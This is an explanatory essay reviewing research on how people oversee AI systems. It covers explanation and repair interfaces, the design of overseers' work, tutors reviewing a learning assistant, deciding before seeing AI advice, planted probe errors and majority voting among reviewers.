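More surprisingly, people with summaries and warnings succeeded far more often than those with the raw log but were less confident in their results. Perhaps the warnings made them doubt work that they had no easy way to check. If so, explaining a problem without providing a convenient way to fix it can improve people's results while lowering their confidence in those results.

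People left most warnings unresolved even with MUSE. If the averages are per person, they fixed 14 of their 36 warnings. They were most likely to act when the fix was obvious, such as when the agent had tested a model on only one split of the data. They rarely acted on warnings about what the data meant, which take knowledge of the subject to resolve and can't be fixed with a repair button alone.

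### Separating explanation from authority

MUSE made repairs easier and let people intervene earlier, but it also organised the summaries differently and added tools for checking results. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from each change. It also had no group that could repair steps in place without receiving explanations or warnings.

*Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) similarly presents a plan to test five versions of a news website with 500 people, but no results. One version displays only the recommended headlines. A second adds a notice about how the site uses personal data. A third also lets people refuse to share their data, and a fourth instead lets them choose what proportion of the news an AI selects for them. The fifth has all of these features.

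Both versions that let people control the proportion of AI-selected news also include the notice, so the experiment cannot test the effect of that control alone. The notice is a rather weak explanation because it describes what data the site collects, not why it recommended a particular headline. Everyone also sees the same 12 headlines whatever setting they choose. This prevents differences in the news from affecting people's ratings, but it means the experiment can measure only how much control people feel they have.

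To separate the two effects, researchers need four groups: neither explanation nor added authority, explanation only, authority only, and both. Suppose they test the Lisbon agent with a hotel booked for the wrong week. Everyone can cancel the whole trip and start again. The groups with added authority can also change the dates of the hotel without affecting anything else. The groups with explanations see the agent's reasons and the dates it used. Invented results might look like this:

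| Group | Noticed the wrong week | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 10% |
| Explanation only | 50% | 15% |
| Authority only | 30% | 25% |
| Both | 50% | 45% |

Explanation alone increases corrections by 5 percentage points and authority alone by 15. Together they add 35, which is 15 more than the sum of the separate effects. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction:

interaction = (both − authority only) − (explanation only − neither) = (45 − 25) − (15 − 10) = 15 points

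A study with only the first and last groups, similar to the test of EluciDebug, would find the 35-point gain but could not separate the effects of explanation and authority. A study without the authority-only group, like the MUSE experiment, would find that adding authority to an explanation raised corrections by 30 points, but could not show that authority alone would have achieved half of this gain. Without the column for noticing errors, the small effect of explanation alone would look like a failure to inform people, when many of them had noticed the error but not corrected it.

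The drawback is that detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people in total as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. This is a serious obstacle in a field where many experiments have 12 or 15 participants. Researchers would also need to include some correct bookings, so that they can count needless changes, and some wrong explanations, such as a statement that the dates match when they do not. Otherwise, a display that merely persuades people could do as well as one that informs them.

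## Redesigning the overseer's task

Oversight can be poor even when the reviewer has an excellent display. Suppose an employee reviews 100 of an AI agent's hotel bookings every day. Almost all are right, nobody has said whether a slightly expensive hotel counts as an error, and the employee never hears what happened after they rejected a booking. By the third week, they may be clicking through the bookings without reading them, even if the display explains each one clearly.

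Explanations and repair buttons mostly give an overseer knowledge and power, but Sterz and colleagues also require self-control and fitting intentions, both of which depend on the task. Dull work makes it harder to stay attentive. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people searching for something rare miss it mainly because they mentally disengage from the task. If the goal is unclear, even an attentive overseer can't tell whether an output is faulty. An overseer who never sees the effect of a correction can't learn from it and has little reason to make another.

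### Five characteristics of good oversight work

Organisational psychologists use the term work design for the content and organisation of people's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) applies a general model of work design to overseers' interfaces. The model, SMART (Parker and Knight, 2024), is named after the initials of its five characteristics. The examples in the table come from workshops in which people designed an interface for overseeing an AI that grades student tests.

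| Characteristic | What the overseer needs | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills and a worthwhile contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
| Mastery | An understanding of the AI and of their own role, and feedback on results | Statistics showing how a correction changed the grades |
| Autonomous | Some choice of when and how to check | Ways to sort and group the answers |
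| Relational | Contact with other overseers and with the people affected | A page for sharing odd answers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load, and duties that do not conflict | Asking the AI to grade again instead of regrading by hand |

Faas and colleagues divided the five characteristics into twelve points for designers to consider. They don't present these as rules, because improving one characteristic can harm another. For example, some participants wanted the AI to have a human-like character they could talk to. Such a character might make the work less lonely, but it could also bias the overseer in the AI's favour.

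### Overseers who went back to grading

Each of the four workshops had three participants, all of whom had graded student work in computer science or psychology. In the first of two sessions, they had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the grades and identify possible errors.

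Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later judged this inefficient, and one participant complained, "You still had to read everything". Another knew the task was to oversee the AI but went back to grading out of habit because the answers looked like the exams they used to grade.

The groups then discussed checking only some of the work, such as answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and tests that students might fail because the AI had been too strict. One participant had looked for undeserved points, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking them away. Another had looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed and found this more satisfying, reasoning that too many points do not hurt a student. An overseer who works this way may find the task more meaningful, but will miss answers that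 the AI graded too generously.

In the second session, the groups made paper models of their ideal interface. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test and kept only one for finishing the whole task, to avoid slipping back into grading. Unlike an approval prompt for every action, this design would leave no record of which tests the overseer had looked at, although a record of clicks is weak evidence of judgement. The groups' models also included progress bars, reminders to stop, and a "Board of Shame" for strange answers.

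Nobody tested these designs, and 20 minutes is too short to learn what a job is like. Faas and a partly different team therefore followed people who did oversight as part of their jobs.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

The later study by Faas and colleagues used action research, in which researchers observe a problem in its real setting, change something, and then observe again. The team followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course for computer science students over a three-month teaching period. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant each week and write down how the assistant should have behaved.

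One researcher observed twelve weekly staff meetings without joining the discussion. The tutors described their experiences in workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and filled in four questionnaires. The researchers coded the workshop recordings and meeting notes for themes, using the five characteristics as a framework. They were not on the teaching team, which probably made it easier for tutors to complain.

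By the first workshop, the tutors had few complaints about their freedom or workload, but they found the task "boring" and "tedious", and seven of the eight were unsure what effect their comments had. One said that writing them felt "like giving an opinion". Another said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. One tutor did describe correcting the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit", but over the term, tutors mentioned the oversight task less and less in their weekly meetings.

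### Six changes in week nine

The researchers responded with six changes, all introduced in week 9. This left about three weeks for the second round of observation.

| Change | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length | Popular, and made the work more varied |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation and a comment for the others | Popular, and tutors wanted to include students |
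| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student, who could not reply | Used more for direct corrections than for contact |
| Change to the assistant | Revised its instructions once, based on tutors' feedback | Made the purpose clearer, but doubts about impact remained |

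Seven of the eight tutors valued the filter because it let them choose the most interesting conversations. After the changes, the tutors' ratings of how stimulating they found the work varied more, which suggests that some tutors benefited more than others. The task was still repetitive, and some tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so that one comment could cover them all.

Peer sharing gave the tutors what one called "a sense of community". They had already been sharing anonymised conversations privately, so the new page met an existing need. Yet all but one tutor rated the oversight task as equally or less relational afterwards. Faas and colleagues suggest that sharing with colleagues made tutors more aware of how little contact with students the task gave them.

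Another possible explanation is that the questionnaire had only two items on this characteristic: whether tutors had the chance to get to know others, and whether the results of their oversight were likely to affect other people's lives. A tutor who enjoyed the sharing page but had come to doubt their influence on students could therefore have given lower ratings overall.

Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other, although the tutors were still unsure in the second workshop whether their interventions made a difference. The three mastery items were about feedback on the tutor's own performance and clear goals, not about any effect on the assistant. The feedback inbox alone could have raised the ratings on two of those items.

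The researchers changed the assistant to let tutors see such an effect. They collected the recurring themes in the tutors' feedback and rewrote the assistant's instructions so that it explained context more briefly and gave away less in its hints. At least one tutor noticed the change. Afterwards, tutors found it easier to explain that their work was meant to improve the assistant for future students. But the researchers made only one such update, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it routinely change what students saw. In the second workshop, one tutor still asked whether anyone would use the reviews to improve the AI.

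### What an interface cannot supply

Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot make up for a missing link between an overseer's intervention and its effects on the system and the people it serves. In their view, when tutors can't tell whether their feedback matters, the problem is how the oversight is arranged rather than the interface.

The argument is convincing because the tutors' doubts were largely justified. For most of the term, their feedback did not change the assistant, and an honest display could not have shown that it did. A misleading display might have satisfied them, as settings that did nothing satisfied users of a social media feed. However, the study doesn't rule out that interface design could help further once feedback does change the assistant. A page that traced each revision to the comments behind it might have removed some of the doubt, but it was not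 among the six changes.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Tutors asked for guidance so they would all judge by the same rules. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard and show where tutors disagree, but someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave. Without that decision, researchers couldn't count the tutors' hits and false alarms.

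Some tutors enjoyed the task because they learned from the assistant's conversations. Designers could build on this, but Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

All of this comes from eight tutors on one course. There was no comparison group, and the six changes were introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects from one another or from end-of-term pressures. Those pressures may explain why ratings of tolerability fell somewhat. Most of the conclusions come from tutors' comments, and some of the researchers had developed the framework used to sort those comments. The study is good evidence of what bothered these tutors, but it did not measure whether they found more of the assistant's mistakes after the redesign.

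### Whether better work leads to better oversight

Changing a task to improve performance can make the work less satisfying for the person doing it. In *Give Me a Choice* (2024), 274 people oversaw simulated drones through ten critical situations. Depending on the group, an AI narrowed the six possible actions to one, two or four, or left all six available. People with only one option performed better, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over time. The AI in this experiment was perfect, so restricting people to its choice could only help performance. If the AI had made mistakes, people with only one option could not have corrected them. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous performed better, though doing well may also have made them feel more autonomous.

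Some evidence suggests that motivation helps people find rare problems. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people miss fewer rare targets when they are interested in the task for its own sake. This finding fits the case for stimulating work, but the study concerns visual search, not the review of an AI's output.

Workload seems to matter as well. According to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, people were less likely to resolve conflicts that automation had missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own usual level. The researchers measured workload but didn't control it, so harder moments could have caused both the strain and the failures. To find out whether changing a task improves error detection, researchers have to change the task and measure how many errors people catch.

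### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One way to change the task is to have the overseer decide before seeing the AI's advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Half saw the advice before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

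The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. During the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. For the last ten recordings, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Deciding before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, people who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The reported averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.09 for that gap alone, so the evidence that deciding first did harm is weak.

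In the group that decided first, initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so people lost accuracy when they revised those answers. There were only two possible answers. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so its answers contradicted only correct first answers, and anyone who switched to the AI's answer gave up a correct one.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves more than the AI, since their confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have contributed. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. No block showed what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where people and AI together do better than both the AI alone and unassisted people.

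The result conflicts with the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs that made people think first reduced overreliance. It is closer to the result of *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI that worked well. They scored 85% on average when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they formed their own first, compared with 75% using only conventional resources. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

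Deciding first may still be worthwhile if it keeps people in practice. Schlicker and colleagues raise this possibility, and staying in practice would address Bainbridge's worry that skills fade without use. An experiment with one short session cannot test whether deciding first preserves skills.

### Planting known errors in the work

Another approach is to make errors less rare. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling screeners when they have found one. It mainly uses these images to train screeners and monitor their performance.

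Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and students did not learn whether their answers were right. Everyone did one session with only these displays and another with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. For some students, the extra displays all contained a T and were scattered through the session, while for others they came in one block and half contained a T.

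Both kinds of extra display helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition, so the students had become better at finding Ts, not just more willing to report them.

In the second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that planted targets drew people's attention towards items that looked like them, but didn't make people inspect more items overall. If visual search is a fair guide, planting hotel bookings for the wrong week would help a reviewer spot other bookings for the wrong week, but not an email to the wrong colleague.

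An employer could avoid the loss of trust that Bainbridge warned about by telling reviewers immediately when an error was planted. But a fourth experiment suggests that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. Reviewers who think of planted errors as separate from the system's own might therefore benefit less from them.

A field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* tested a similar idea on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the unlabelled images. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on those. When half of the known images were cancerous instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. They also missed fewer when asked for a probability instead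 of a yes or no. The benefit for oversight remains to be tested, because participants were labelling cells rather than checking an AI's work.

Warning people takes less effort than planting errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong advice about one type of sample, then classified more samples without it. Those who had been warned about AI error were less likely to keep making the AI's mistake. Teaching people which errors to expect may be harder. According to *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), an earlier method of teaching people an AI's failure patterns did not work for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents.

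### Sharing the job

An employer might instead have several people check each output and follow the majority. This can backfire when errors are rare. In an experiment that *Managing Cognitive Bias* analyses, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images contained one, so each student detected a cancerous cell with probability p = 0.489. If three such people judge independently, the probability that at least two of them detect it is:

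p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.484

The majority does slightly worse than one person, and with seven people its detection rate falls to about 0.476. In the students' data, the majority's miss rate also rose as the group grew. If either of two people could raise the alarm, they would miss only about 26% of cancerous cells (0.511²) but raise more false alarms. The miss rate would probably be higher in practice, because people who rarely see a target tend to make the same mistakes.

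Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving part of the overseer's job to people who can see more cases. A physician under time pressure hears a few recordings and may not find out for weeks which diagnoses were right. A hospital or developer can monitor results across thousands of patients and notice, for example, that an AI has suddenly stopped reporting heart murmurs.
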